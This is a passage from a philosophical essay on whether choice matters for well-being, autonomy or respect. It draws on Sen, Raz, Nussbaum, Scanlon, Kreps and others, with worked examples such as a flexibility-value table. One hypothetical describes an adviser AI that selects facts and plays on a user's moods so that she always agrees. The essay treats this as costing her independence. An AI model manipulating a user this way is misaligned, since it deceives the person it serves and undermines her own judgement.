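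### Endorsing a life one never chose

Perhaps what matters is a person's attitude to her life, whoever chose it. G. A. Cohen objected that Sen's emphasis on freedom makes well-being too "athletic", since people benefit from many things, such as clean air, without exercising freedom to get them. Serena Olsaretti, in "Endorsement and Freedom in Amartya Sen's Capability Approach" (2005), defends Sen by proposing that valuable functionings contribute to a person's well-being when she endorses them. To endorse a functioning is, roughly, to regard it as worth having in one's own life. A person can endorse breathing clean air without doing anything to get it. Endorsement also distinguishes Sen's two hungry people, because the religious man endorses going without food and the poor woman does not.

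Olsaretti connects endorsement with force and choice, which gives freedom a role. On one reading, a person who does something only because she has no acceptable alternative is not doing it because she endorses it. Acceptable alternatives allow her to live as she does because she values that life. Options would then matter for the sake of endorsement, and we wouldn't need to give them a separate value.

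But suppose a person endorses a life she never chose. Medieval parents sometimes gave young children to monasteries. Agnes's parents give her to a convent when she is seven, and she can never leave. At forty she knows a lot about her sisters' marriages and her brother's shop. After thinking it over, she concludes that hers is the life worth living, and she stays for that reason. Clara entered the same convent at twenty-five, after turning down a marriage and a share in her father's business. The two women have the same daily life and endorse it equally.

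If only endorsement matters, neither life is better in this respect. On Raz's view, Clara's is better, because she made the decision that shaped her life, while Agnes made only smaller decisions within hers. We may suspect that Agnes came to love the convent because it was all she had, and the philosopher Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions*, agrees that unconsciously adapting one's preferences to one's options in this way undermines autonomy. But even if her judgement is sound, Wall would think that her life lacks something, because it fits what she cares about but is not under her control.

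The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two values that "autonomy" can mean. *Non-alienation* is living in accordance with one's own deepest commitments, and *sovereignty* is having the final say. Agnes has the first without the second. Wall quotes Enoch's view that a life is especially a person's own if her values shape it *because* her choices do. Agnes's life fits her values, but by good fortune.

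A supporter of endorsement can reply that Agnes has considered everything and finds nothing missing from her life. To insist that something is missing, we have to say that control would benefit her even though she doesn't want it. But Sen answered the charge of paternalism by saying that we should respect a person's considered evaluation. Wall assumes that autonomy is good for people whatever they think of it, so he can't use the example to persuade someone who doubts this.

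Clara's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Wall, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, distinguishes an *autonomously chosen life* from *autonomous living*, in which a person goes on making her own decisions. In Mill's example, a woman freely enters a polygamous marriage that then leaves her with no say. Wall thinks autonomous living is what benefits people, though he allows for binding commitments such as an equal marriage, since making them is one way to direct a life. If Clara's vows are as strict as the convent's rules for Agnes, Clara made one major decision that Agnes did not, but she has had no more control over her life since.

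### Whether authorship requires real alternatives

Agnes stays because she wants to, and the locked gate plays no part in her reasons. Harry Frankfurt used cases like this in "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969) to argue that a person can be responsible for an act she couldn't have avoided. In one such case, Black wants Jones to commit a murder and could make him do it, but prefers to intervene only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to go ahead for reasons of his own, and Black does nothing. Jones seems fully responsible, though he couldn't have avoided the act. Frankfurt concludes that responsibility depends on why a person acted.

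If the same is true of authorship, then a person is the author of whatever she does for her own reasons, and options are at most a means to this. Sebastian Silva-Leander (2011), in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, draws a similar view from Kant. He argues that a person's own decision to pursue a religious goal causes her to fast, and proposes assessing freedom by how people decide and what they choose, without trying to measure the opportunities they didn't take.

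Wall rejects this for autonomy. He imagines someone who deliberates over several options and picks the best, then learns that it was the only one she had. She acted for her own reasons, but Wall thinks she would judge that her choice lacked something significant, because autonomy depends on what she could have done if she had decided differently. Her disappointment is weak evidence for his view. She is unlikely to mind learning that a restaurant had run out of everything except the soup she ordered, but she may mind a great deal if she learns that no other career was ever open to her. This difference fits the autonomy theorists' concern with whole lives better than it fits a general rule about choices.

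Black may also be misleading because he is a person with power over Jones. If we replace him with a door that happens to be stuck, the case seems much less sinister, which suggests that Raz's condition of independence explains the unease. The man in the pit shows that a lack of options can matter even when nobody else is to blame. But he also lacks nearly everything he could want, so his case doesn't show whether someone who has a good life and acts for her own reasons also needs alternatives.

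Frankfurt's argument is a weaker objection to Hurka. In a case from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a man sees a child drowning and decides not to attempt a rescue. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. He is to blame for not trying, but he does not seem responsible for the child's not being rescued. People may therefore be responsible for what they do when they have no alternative, but not for failing to bring about what was impossible. Hurka needs only the claim about failures. Agnes can be responsible for staying in the convent, but unlike Clara, she isn't responsible for not being a shopkeeper.

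### Where authorship and Sen's view differ

In *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, Tulsa Jansson (2016) argues that Sen's idea of freedom coincides with personal autonomy, since he wants people to examine their values critically and choose what they have reason to value. This is a plausible account of what Sen cares about. But refined functionings, which describe what a person does and what else she could have done, can leave out things that bear on whether she directs her own life.

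Sen's "refined functioning" describes what a person does and the alternatives she had, but not how she came to decide. Suppose a recruiter lies to a young man and plays on his fears until he joins the army, though he could still have become a carpenter or gone to university. If those options were as open to him as to a friend who enlisted after careful thought, both have the same refined functioning. Raz would say that the young man lacked independence, which is one of Raz's conditions for autonomy. Sen could add "deciding without manipulation" to the list of functionings, but he would be borrowing Raz's condition, because a description of the alternatives doesn't show whether someone was manipulated.

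A person's history also matters. At forty, Agnes and Clara do the same things and have the same alternatives, so their refined functionings that year are the same. An assessor would find a difference only by describing their whole lives, and Sen's notation doesn't specify the period to assess. Autonomy theorists have a reason to prefer the whole life, because they are interested in whether a person has shaped it.

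In other cases Sen finds a loss where Raz finds none. Sen describes the man whose pantry was robbed during his fast as no longer fasting. For Raz, a single day without food in the house still leaves the man an adequate range of options, so his life is no less autonomous. On Silva-Leander's account he was fasting all along, since his own decision was the reason he went without food. Sen can also allow a bad option to add to the value of an act, as when a person who could have taken revenge forgives instead, whereas Raz denies that autonomy requires any such option.

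These differences matter in the case of the adviser AI. The AI recommends, Hanna decides, and every other life remains open to her, so her refined functioning is the same however the AI presents its advice. But if it selects facts and plays on her moods so that she always agrees, then on Raz's view she has lost her independence, even though she still has all her options.

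## The view that people are owed choice whether or not it makes their lives better

A surgeon is sure that an operation would give her patient ten more good years. The patient understands this and refuses. If the surgeon operates anyway and is right, the patient's life goes better, but most people would say that the surgeon wronged the patient. Wall sets cases like this aside because he is asking how autonomy benefits the person who has it. Other philosophers start from them and hold that people owe one another certain choices out of respect or justice, whether or not choosing improves the chooser's life.

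### Capability as the aim of government

Nussbaum makes this idea central to the capability approach. Her *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment. She argues that once government has brought a citizen up to the threshold for a capability, it should let her decide how to use it. A person with enough food may fast, and a person with enough leisure may prefer to work all day. But someone who works all day because no law limits her employer's demands lacks the capability to play, and her government has failed her.

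Nussbaum gives two reasons why governments should secure capabilities without requiring people to exercise them. First, citizens hold different views of how to live, and a government that required everyone to be well nourished would override the believer who cares more about her fast than about her health. Second, compulsion spoils some functionings, since enforced play isn't play. The point about play, like Sen's point about fasting, concerns what the functioning is worth. The point about disagreement would hold even if good nourishment were better for every citizen, including the believer, because it concerns how a government may treat people who don't share its opinions.

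Nussbaum allows exceptions. Government may make children go to school, because they will need what school gives them when they are adults. It may sometimes promote an adult's health or safety directly if the person's other capabilities depend on it. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she says that officials should treat citizens with respect rather than offer respect as an option they can decline.

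Practical reason, the ability to form a view of what is good and to reflect critically on the plan of one's own life, has a special role on the list. Nussbaum thinks it should be part of all the other capabilities, as should affiliation, the ability to live with and for others. Work, for example, should let a person use her mind and not treat her as a cog in a machine. In *Creating Capabilities* she considers people whom the state feeds well but who have no say over their own food and health. She thinks their situation falls short of human dignity because the state is looking after them as we look after infants. Hanna's guardian AI looks after her in much the same way.

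### Whether practical reason is a claim about the good

Nussbaum also says that someone who uses her senses without thought and planning uses them in a way that is not fully human. If a functioning that is not fully human is worth less to the person who has it, then Hanna's health and friendships are worth less to her under the guardian. On that reading, government should leave people their choices because chosen functionings are better, and Nussbaum's position would be a version of Sen's.

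A woman who joins the army eats, sleeps and dresses as her officers tell her. If Nussbaum is ranking functionings, the soldier's dinners are less human than a civilian's, and a government that believed this would have some reason to discourage people from enlisting. If she is describing how others may treat a competent adult, the dinners are fine because the soldier agreed to take orders. Nussbaum's political view requires the second reading, because she offers her list as something that people with very different ideas of a good life can all accept, and many of them admire obedience. Her wording fits the first reading better, since it describes the functioning rather than the treatment. She could give up that wording without changing her political view, because her objection to feeding adults like infants needs only the claim about treatment.

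A critic can still ask why planning one's own life matters enough for government to secure it for everyone. Jansson raises a similar question about Sen, who refuses to list the valuable capabilities and leaves that to public discussion and personal reflection. She points out that he takes reflection itself to be valuable, although no process of reflection produced that verdict. So he too assumes that something is good for people whatever they think, a position philosophers call perfectionism. Nussbaum can reply that equal respect is a principle about what people owe each other, and that every theory of justice needs some such principle. The reply seems right, but it doesn't make her view neutral. Someone who believes that elders should decide for the young, or husbands for wives, will reject her account of respect even if he agrees with her about well-being.

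### How much paternalism remains

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices for her own good, by someone who assumes he knows better than she does. Ian Carter (2014) argues in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* that a theory that aims at capabilities only partly avoids paternalism, though it seems to avoid it entirely.

Carter begins by noting that capability theorists have explained the value of freedom in several ways, some of them incompatible. Each explanation implies a different relation between functionings and capabilities, and he examines three, which permit different amounts of paternalism. If a theorist wants government to secure capabilities because free people usually end up with good functionings, she has no objection to force where it works better. If she instead holds that a functioning is worth more when a person has chosen it, she has a reason not to use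 force, but she may still steer people towards the functionings she approves of.

Olsaretti's proposal, that functionings improve a person's life when she endorses them, has a similar weakness. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, objects that on this proposal capabilities are only a means of getting people to endorse good functionings. If better brainwashing produced endorsement more reliably than options did, the reason for giving people options would disappear. Olsaretti answers that we don't know enough to tell when force would lead to endorsement in the long run. Begon and Carter both find this a poor safeguard, because it protects people only as long as paternalists are bad at producing endorsement.

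According to Carter, capability theorists move back and forth between their explanations because they want to avoid both paternalism and fetishism. They lean towards capabilities to avoid paternalism. Fetishism means valuing something that is only a means as if it mattered in itself. Sen accuses people who measure advantage by goods of this, but the same charge could be made against anyone who reports that everyone in a town *could* be healthy and ignores how many people are ill. To avoid it, theorists lean back towards functionings.

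Carter proposes a fourth account, on which freedom also has value regardless of what in particular a person is free to do. He calls this its non-specific value and argues that only this account would remove all paternalism. If capability theorists reject it, their reasons must come from outside the capability approach. His argument helps to explain why a list of capabilities isn't neutral even if nobody has to use them. A town that lets residents choose among free swimming, choir practice and chess has already decided that these activities deserve public money and greyhound racing doesn't. This is at most a faint kind of paternalism, since residents can still go to the races at their own expense.

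Begon accepts that a theory free of paternalism has to value non-specific freedom, but denies that this entitles people to every freedom equally. She suggests thinking of capabilities as areas of life over which people have control. Government owes people control over their health and shouldn't tell them how to use it, but it doesn't owe them the ability to buy a Stradivarius. She accepts that, on this view, a government shouldn't rid a region of malaria without consulting the people who live there, just as it shouldn't sterilise a person without her consent. Since no individual can control the malaria in a region, she thinks the residents should decide together. This requirement sounds excessive for malaria, which hardly anyone would vote to keep, but much more reasonable in her other example, in which industry would bring badly needed jobs to a landscape but end the residents' life among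 its animals and plants. Somebody must still judge which areas of life people should control, but judging that health matters assumes much less than judging that everyone should be healthy.

Capability theorists have usually replied to the charge of paternalism by saying that they will seldom require functionings. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) uses Nussbaum's remarks about exceptions to derive five categories in which a capability theory can hardly avoid promoting functionings. He argues that some of these categories may grow until promoting functionings is no longer exceptional. For example, if government may require a functioning because other capabilities depend on it, it may require vaccination. But the same argument applies to exercise, sleep and sobriety, which also affect what a person will be able to do at sixty. How far the argument extends depends on how high the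 threshold is, how many capabilities are on the list, and whether people have to live with losses that result from their own choices.

### Scanlon's reasons for wanting a choice

Nussbaum's appeal to dignity doesn't settle which choices people are owed. People don't feel slighted, for example, when the water company chooses its own pipes. In his 1986 Tanner Lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes the choices people are owed from those they aren't, starting from the reasons people have for wanting an outcome to depend on what they choose.

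Some of these reasons are instrumental. A diner wants to order her own meal because she is likely to pick something she will enjoy. This depends on what she knows, so in an unfamiliar restaurant she may do better if a well-travelled friend orders for her.

Choosing can also have what Scanlon called demonstrative value in these lectures and later renamed representative value, because the result expresses something about the chooser. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would pick something she liked better, because a present he picked shows his memory and his feelings. He wants to furnish his own home for the same sort of reason, even if a decorator would do it better. Representative value can be negative. If a friend and a stranger have applied for the same job, he might prefer that someone else decide, so that the outcome doesn't reflect how he weighs loyalty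 against merit.

Choosing has symbolic value where people normally make a certain kind of choice for themselves unless they are incompetent, because refusing them the choice then implies that they are incompetent. In his later article *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon gives the example of teenagers whose mothers insist on choosing their clothes, and who may feel humiliated even if the clothes are good. The diner may likewise order for herself to avoid looking ignorant, even if she eats a worse dinner as a result.

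So far these are only an individual's reasons for wanting a choice. Scanlon's theory of morality turns them into claims on other people. He thinks an institution is legitimate only if we can justify it to each person it affects, on grounds that she couldn't reasonably reject. People can reasonably reject an arrangement that gives them no say in their own lives when it could easily have given them one.

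In such arguments, the importance of a choice is its *normalized* value, a rough standard that we apply to everyone. For instance, we assume that it is very important for people to choose what they wear and whom they live with, and much less important for them to choose what others wear, even though some people would disagree. So a man who doesn't care about clothes has the same claim to choose his own as one who cares about them a great deal.

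A person can also have a choice in the sense that matters without making one. Suppose a closing gym writes to its members that it will give away anything left in the lockers after 1 April. One member means to collect his shoes and tennis racquet but forgets. He never decided to give them up, but Scanlon thinks the gym may give them away because it gave him the opportunity to collect them.

In *Value of choice*, Tom Walker applies the idea of symbolic value to medicine. A patient may see no point in choosing between two very similar antibiotics, because his doctor knows more than he does and the choice won't shape his life. He may still want her to offer him the choice, because if she offers it to other patients and not to him, he learns that she considers him less competent or less important than them. According to Walker, this would wrong him. If he is offered the choice and hands it to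 his doctor or his daughter, nobody has wronged him. On this view Hanna has no complaint against the delegate AI, which decides because she lets it.

Walker thinks doctors' duty is mainly to accept patients' refusals, not to do whatever patients ask. A doctor who declines to prescribe a useless drug implies nothing about the patient's competence. Walker thinks the duty to accept refusals extends to some patients whose autonomy is in doubt. If a hospital lets younger adults go home against medical advice, it should let an older man with failing abilities do the same, provided he can still make the decision. Requiring him to first show a better understanding than the others have to show would be demeaning.

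Symbolic value depends on what other people in the same society get to choose. In a village where parents choose everyone's occupation, a daughter learns nothing about her own standing when her parents choose her occupation. If guardian AIs ran everybody's affairs, having one would likewise imply nothing about Hanna in particular. Nussbaum's objection would still apply, because a whole population can be treated like infants.

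### When to aim at functionings

Nussbaum presents the priority of choice over achievement as essential to the capability approach. Robeyns (2016) disagrees in *Capabilitarianism*. She thinks a capability theory can aim at functionings, capabilities or a mixture, depending on its purpose and the people concerned.

Capability theorists agree that functionings should come first for infants and for people with severe cognitive disabilities. The case for leaving choices to a person depends on her being able to make them. If she can't, someone has to choose for her or help her choose.

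Robeyns gives two reasons for sometimes aiming at functionings for competent adults as well. The first, which she calls the reason from human nature, is that adults make systematic mistakes. They make many decisions out of habit or impulse, and arbitrary features of a situation lead them to harm their own interests unintentionally. A theory of government should take people as they are, so it may include some paternalism, probably modest. The second reason is institutional. A welfare state that supports its citizens generously may expect them to learn to read, gain some qualifications and speak a language in which they can find work.

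These reasons have different implications for respect. A state that requires people to learn the language so that they can contribute is asking them to do their share for the people who support them, not overriding their judgement about their own good. Someone who finds the demand too heavy can object that it is unfair, but not that it is paternalistic.

The reason based on human nature is paternalistic, and Scanlon's account helps show when people may resent it. He thinks a law that restricts people for their own good is likely to seem justified if the possible loss is very serious and people choose badly in the circumstances where the choice arises. The choice should also express little about the person making it, and the tendency to get it wrong should be so common that the law doesn't mark out any group as inferior. Mistakes that come from human nature meet this last condition better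 than most. Seat belt laws seem to meet all the conditions, and Scanlon regards the lost freedom as trivial, though he notes that some people mind even a warning buzzer. Resentment makes more sense if the people a law restricts don't think they are making a mistake and value different things from the majority.

### Wronged but no worse off

If we owe people choice as a matter of respect or justice, then taking a choice away can wrong someone even if it leaves them no worse off. Begon draws this conclusion in reply to Cohen, who objected that people benefit from many things they did nothing to bring about. She agrees with him about well-being but denies that this settles what government should do. In her view, government owes people control over their lives because it should respect them as agents.

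Begon uses forced sterilisation to show that an insult to someone's agency needn't make her worse off. Suppose officials sterilise a woman who never wanted children and never would have. They may take away nothing she values, and she may even be glad of the result, but Begon thinks they insult her agency by treating her decision as theirs to make. A person can also be worse off without anyone insulting her, as when a patient can't get the drug she wants because the hospital has run out.

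The surgeon's patient is a weaker example than she seems. Someone might say that she was worse off in one respect, because she lost control over her own body, but better off overall, because she gained ten years. For Hanna we need a stronger claim, that a person can be wronged without being worse off in any respect. Suppose a clerk throws Rosa's ballot away. Her candidate wins by thousands of votes, nobody ever finds out, and her life continues as it would have. The clerk has wronged Rosa in particular and owes her an apology, but it is hard to name anything in her life that went worse.

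A well-being theorist can answer that being respected is itself a functioning. Nussbaum's list includes being treated as someone whose worth is equal to that of others, and Sen's examples include appearing in public without shame. Cohen's point about passive benefits supports this answer, since a person can gain or lose standing without doing anything. Rosa used to be a citizen whose vote counted, and at this election she wasn't. She doesn't know this, just as the man whose pantry thieves had emptied didn't know that he was no longer fasting. Because she lost something, this answer also explains why the apology is due to her and not just to the electoral authority.

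The answer has two drawbacks. We can tell that Rosa lost something only because we already know that the clerk owed her a counted vote, so the loss can't explain why he owed it. The size of the loss also doesn't match the seriousness of the wrong. A friend who cared only about how well Rosa's life went would probably rather spare her a week of toothache than have her vote counted, since it made no difference to the result. But paying for her dental treatment wouldn't excuse the clerk for failing to count her vote.

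A better version of the reply starts from Scanlon, whose reasons for wanting a choice are all reasons *for the chooser*. If choosing never brought anyone better results, expressed nothing about anyone and had no bearing on anyone's standing, it is hard to see why we would owe it to each other. On this version, we owe people choice because of what it generally does for people, but what we owe each person doesn't vary with what it does for her. Normalized value makes this possible. The clerk wrongs Rosa because voters in general have good reason to want their votes counted, and the rule that protects them also protects a voter whose ballot made no difference.

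Begon and Nussbaum would resist this, because they treat respect for agency as basic. But they also have to say which choices respect requires, and that is difficult without asking what people have reason to want. If the well-being theorist is right, Hanna can have a complaint against the guardian even if an economist finds no loss in her life. Her complaint would be weaker in any area where people have little reason to want a say.

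## The view that choice matters only for its results

Many economists and some philosophers think choosing has no value beyond its results. They can still regard choice as extremely important, because a person usually knows her own tastes better than anyone else does, she can change course when her circumstances change, and people who choose for others often serve their own interests. But on this view, a person loses nothing if she gets the same results without choosing.

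The view is plausible only if "results" includes more than the job or the dinner a person ends up with. It also has to include her feelings about having no say, the skills she keeps up by making decisions, and what other people think of her.

Standard consumer theory is a simple version of this view, because it values a shopper's budget set by the bundle she picks. If the price of oysters triples and she never buys oysters, she can no longer afford many bundles, but on this view she is no worse off. If the price of bread rises, she is worse off, because she buys bread. This seems right if we only want to know how much rising prices have cost her, and Sen grants that this "no-nonsense" view is easy to understand if having choices has no importance of its own. Economists haven't always held it. Sen cites John Hicks, who wrote that for Adam Smith and his successors the gain in efficiency was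 only a secondary argument for economic freedom, and that economists largely forgot the main argument during the nineteenth century.

The oyster example assumes that the shopper will never want oysters, but she may be less sure of this than an economist who predicts her choices from last year's receipts.

### Keeping options open

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps studied how people rank sets of options from which they will choose later, as when someone picks a restaurant in the morning and a dish in the evening. Elementary evaluation values a set by one of its members, so the combination of two sets is worth no more than the better of the two. Kreps allows the combined set to be better than either.

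Suppose Tomas has to make plans on Monday for Friday evening. He can buy a concert ticket, book a table at a quiet restaurant, or do both and choose between them on Friday. He will be either lively or tired by then, and he thinks the two are equally likely.

| | Lively on Friday | Tired on Friday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concert | 10 | 2 |
| Restaurant | 4 | 8 |

If he arranges only the concert, he can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. The restaurant alone also gives him ½ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 6. If he arranges both, he will go to the concert if he is lively and to the restaurant if he is tired, so he can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9. Having both options is worth 3 more to him than having either one alone, although he attaches no value to choosing itself.

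In general, let *p*(*s*) be the probability of a future state *s*, and *u*(*x*, *s*) the value of option *x* in that state. The value of a set *S* is then *V*(*S*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · max *u*(*x*, *s*), where the maximum is over the options in *S* and the sum is over the states. The surer Tomas is that he will be lively, the less the second option matters to him. If the probability that he will be lively is *p*, where *p* is at least a half, the concert alone is worth 2 + 8*p* and having both options is worth 8 + 2*p*. The difference is 6 − 6*p*, which falls from 3 at even odds to 0 when he is certain.

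So someone who cares only about results can have a good reason to mind losing an option she never uses. Even if Tomas goes to the concert, the table he booked was worth having on Monday, just as insurance was worth having on a house that didn't burn down. The economist James Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, compares Kreps's idea with "option value", which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. People may be willing to pay to keep a hospital or a park open even though they may never go there.

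Kreps also proved a theorem in the other direction, from a person's ranking of sets to her possible tastes. It requires that adding options never makes a set worse, and that options which bring no gain when added to a set also bring none when added to any larger set containing it. Anyone whose ranking meets both conditions ranks sets *as if* she had several possible future tastes and added up the best she could do under each.

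This makes it hard to detect a person who values choice for its own sake. If a woman ranks sets only by the number of options in them, her ranking meets both conditions. But if there are ten possible options, we can describe her equally well as having ten equally likely moods, in each of which she wants a different one of the ten and nothing else. A set of four then gives her a four in ten chance of finding what she wants, and a set of five gives her a five in ten chance, so both descriptions produce the same ranking. Foster reports a related result about a measure proposed by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which assigns probabilities to a person's possible tastes. If all possible tastes are equally likely, the measure can reduce to counting options.

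A person may prefer larger sets of options because she values choosing in itself or because she is unsure what she will want. Kreps's formula would fit her ranking in either case, so neither her preference nor the formula's success shows which reason she has. To find out, we would have to ask her or find a case in which she has no doubt about what she will want.

In Kreps's model, several different sets of future tastes can explain the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let people rank a richer collection of sets and found conditions under which essentially only one set of future tastes will do. They also allowed people to prefer a smaller set in some circumstances, as a form of commitment. Someone who is giving up alcohol, for example, may prefer a restaurant without a wine list because she knows what she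 might order after a bad day.

### The costs of having a choice

In "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that having fewer options can be better for many reasons. The opposite view, that having more options is never worse, seems almost like a truth of logic. *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of Pomona College course notes on the essay, summarizes the reasoning. Nobody has to take an extra option, so a person who doesn't want it can't be worse off, and a person who does want it will be better off. Dworkin replies that gaining an option can change a person's situation even if she never takes it.

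The most obvious drawback of having to choose is the effort it takes. An employee may spend several evenings comparing forty pension plans, and the best plan may be only slightly better than the one her employer would have given her. She could pick one at random, but then she would be responsible for having done so.

Responsibility for a choice is itself a burden. Before prenatal testing, parents had no say in whether their child had Down's syndrome. According to class notes from Pomona College on Dworkin's discussion, this is now partly a matter of choice, because parents can take a test and, where the law allows, end the pregnancy. Parents who continue the pregnancy may have to justify themselves to relatives who disagree. Refusing the test doesn't restore their old position, because refusing is also a decision.

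Having an option also exposes people to pressure from others. A robber has reason to threaten a shop assistant only if the assistant can open the safe. A possible example involving a whole society comes from Pomona College class notes. Once birth control and abortion were available, having a child outside marriage became the woman's responsibility, and men came under much less pressure to marry. Women who didn't want to use either may have been worse off as a result, although it is unclear from the notes whether women's welfare fell overall.

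Finally, a person who gains an option loses the excuse of not having it. A man whose savings are locked in a pension can truthfully tell his brother that he is unable to lend him money. If the rules change so that he can withdraw the savings, and he still refuses, he has to say that he is unwilling. The brother gets no loan in either case, but in the second he may take offence.

These cases refute the claim that more choice is always better, but they don't show that choice lacks intrinsic value, because something can be good in itself and still have drawbacks that outweigh that good. Someone could say that choosing a pension plan has a little value for its own sake, but less than the evenings lost to choosing it. Dworkin doesn't treat choice as a mere convenience either, since he thinks that other people's recognition of a person as capable of choosing matters in itself. A person can have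 that recognition without having as many options as possible.

### Sen's answer about unwanted decisions

In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen accepts that facing more decisions can make a person's life worse, but he questions whether it always makes her freer. Suppose Eva's electricity company replaces its single tariff with thirty and makes her choose again every month. She has more tariffs to choose from, but she can no longer lead a life in which she never thinks about electricity. If she valued that life, she has lost something she cared about in exchange for options she doesn't want.

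The members of a capability set are whole combinations of functionings, so Eva's new set adds some lives but no longer includes her old one. In the same way, the father with two sick children and one dose of medicine now has to make a decision and can no longer have a life in which he never faced it.

We could treat almost any harm from having a choice in this way. The man with the pension has lost the life in which he keeps his savings without offending his brother. But if we can always explain the harm by some lost life, the claim that greater freedom never harms anyone is made true by how we describe each case, and no example could count against it. Sen doesn't need that claim, since he thinks a person may use her greater freedom to serve a cause and end up worse off.

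People who care only about results can also give Sen's answer. Eva's best life was the quiet one, and she can no longer have it. Elementary evaluation, which here judges a set of possible lives by the best one in it, therefore gives her new set a lower value without assigning any value to choice. Sen has shown that counting decisions is a bad way to measure freedom, but not that freedom matters apart from the lives it makes possible.

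### Judging people by the good in their lives

The philosopher Richard Arneson doubts that the whole capability set matters. In "Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare" (1989), he says it makes no difference to him whether he could trek to the South Pole or eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk, because he has no desire to do either and no reason to expect he ever will want to.

If some capabilities matter and others don't, we need a way to tell them apart. We could rank them by the person's own preferences, but then we would be measuring her opportunity to get what she wants. Or we could rank them by a theory of what is good for people regardless of what they want, but then we could reasonably ask why we shouldn't look directly at how much of that good she has.

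In 1989 Arneson proposed measuring people's opportunity for welfare. By welfare he meant, roughly, the satisfaction of the preferences a person would have about her own life if she thought calmly and knew the facts. We draw her possible lives as the branches of a tree and work out how much welfare she could expect on each. Two people have equal opportunity if the best branches of their trees offer the same expected welfare, the second-best branches do too, and so on. On this view, someone who had a good branch available and foolishly took a bad one has no claim to compensation.

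On Arneson's view, the options a person does not choose affect what she can fairly ask of others, not how well her life goes. Choosing itself affects how well her life goes only through her attitude to it. Arneson counts people's preferences about the decisions they face, so having many decisions to make benefits a woman who enjoys deciding and harms one who dreads it.

He later gave up equality in favour of giving priority to benefiting people who are worse off, and came to think that a person's welfare consists in having things that are good for her regardless of what she wants, such as friendship and achievement. These changes strengthen the case for looking at what people achieve. Suppose a town can pay either for a music school that Ben will never attend or for treatment that will end his back pain. The school would add to his capabilities, but it is hard to see what good it would do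 him.

Judging people by what they achieve risks permitting others to force good lives on them. Arneson partly accepts this and has defended some interference even with informed and voluntary choices. But force often has bad results, including resentment, mistakes about what is good for people, and officials who get used to giving orders. Someone who cares only about results can therefore oppose most paternalism, but not when it actually leaves the person better off.

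### Choice as training

John Stuart Mill also argues in *On Liberty* that people use their faculties of perception and judgement only when they make choices, and that these faculties, like muscles, grow stronger with use. Someone who always follows custom gets no practice in recognising what is best or in wanting it. If others choose well for her, she may be better off for now but less able to manage when they stop.

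This is an instrumental argument, because it values choosing for the abilities that choosing produces. It gives us little reason to care about a person's thousandth choice of breakfast. On this argument, decisions matter more when a person can see and learn from their consequences, and the choices of a woman of twenty matter more than those of a woman with a month to live. The argument would also lose its force if something else developed the same abilities equally well. Trainee pilots, for example, learn to make good decisions in a simulator before they are free to make them in a real aircraft.

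Mill goes further than this. He asks what a person would be worth as a human being if others kept him on a good path without his using these faculties. That suggests he valued a developed mind for itself as well as for the good decisions it leads to. Choice would still be a means to developing the mind, as exercise is a means to strength. If Mill meant that judging for oneself is part of living well, and not only a way to become good at it, he was closer to Raz.

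### Freedom to do things nobody has thought of

Tomas's problem was easy to solve because he knew what he might want on Friday and how likely he was to want it. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter considers people who don't know this. He argues that freedom has non-specific value for them, which he later invoked against paternalism. Non-specific value differs from specific value, which the philosopher Michael Garnett describes as the value of being free to do a particular thing, such as crossing the street.

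Carter compares freedom with money. A woman wants money partly to buy the things she already has in mind and partly to buy whatever she turns out to want later. If someone gave her vouchers for everything on her present shopping list instead of the cash, she could still buy every item but would lose the ability to buy anything else. Freedom is useful in the same way. People's tastes and plans change, they make mistakes, and someone may invent something that nobody can describe today. They therefore have a reason to want freedom in general, including freedoms for which nobody can name a use.

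Kreps came closer to this idea in 1992, when he reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies. In practice, Tomas can put a price on a particular reservation, whereas someone preparing for the unknown can only try to keep a wide range of options open.

This value doesn't depend on any particular use, but that doesn't make it intrinsic. Cash has it too, and few people think that cash is good in itself. If the woman knew everything she would ever want and had a voucher for each item, cash would be no use to her. The economist Friedrich Hayek accepted the parallel conclusion about freedom in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), where he wrote that if there were omniscient people who knew even our future wants, there would be "little case for liberty".

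Carter doesn't say that freedom is only a means. His notion of non-specific value can apply to things that are good in themselves, and Gustafsson lists him with Sen and Isaiah Berlin among those who think freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. Carter told Costella in *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021) that liberals usually assume freedom is an independent standard of evaluation, not defined in terms of utility or well-being. Someone who cares only about results can accept much of this. A company keeps a separate account of its cash because it can't predict what it will need to buy, and liberals might have the same reason to keep a separate account of freedom.

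Freedom can also be useful in this general way for reasons other than ignorance. *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* builds on Olsaretti's link between endorsement and well-being. It argues that we have a reason to protect even people's freedom to live badly, because they are unlikely to endorse what others force on them. That reason also depends on results, and it wouldn't apply to someone who would endorse her life even without that freedom.

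### If results were guaranteed and tastes known

Foster imagines Jill, a new graduate choosing a career. He asks why her other options would have any value if her preferences were fixed and we could predict her choice with certainty. He notes that on the traditional view they would have none.

We can test the view that choice matters only for its results by comparing two lives that differ only in the options available. Suppose Jill wants to be a civil engineer, will always want to be one and will do well at it. In one version of her life she could also have become a teacher, a nurse or a carpenter, and in the other she could only have become an engineer. Suppose too that her judgement is equally good in both, that she never feels trapped, and that nobody treats her differently. Someone who holds this view has to say the two lives are equally good. Sen can say the second is a little worse.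 Raz would probably think it much worse, because a single possible occupation leaves her little part in deciding the course of her life.

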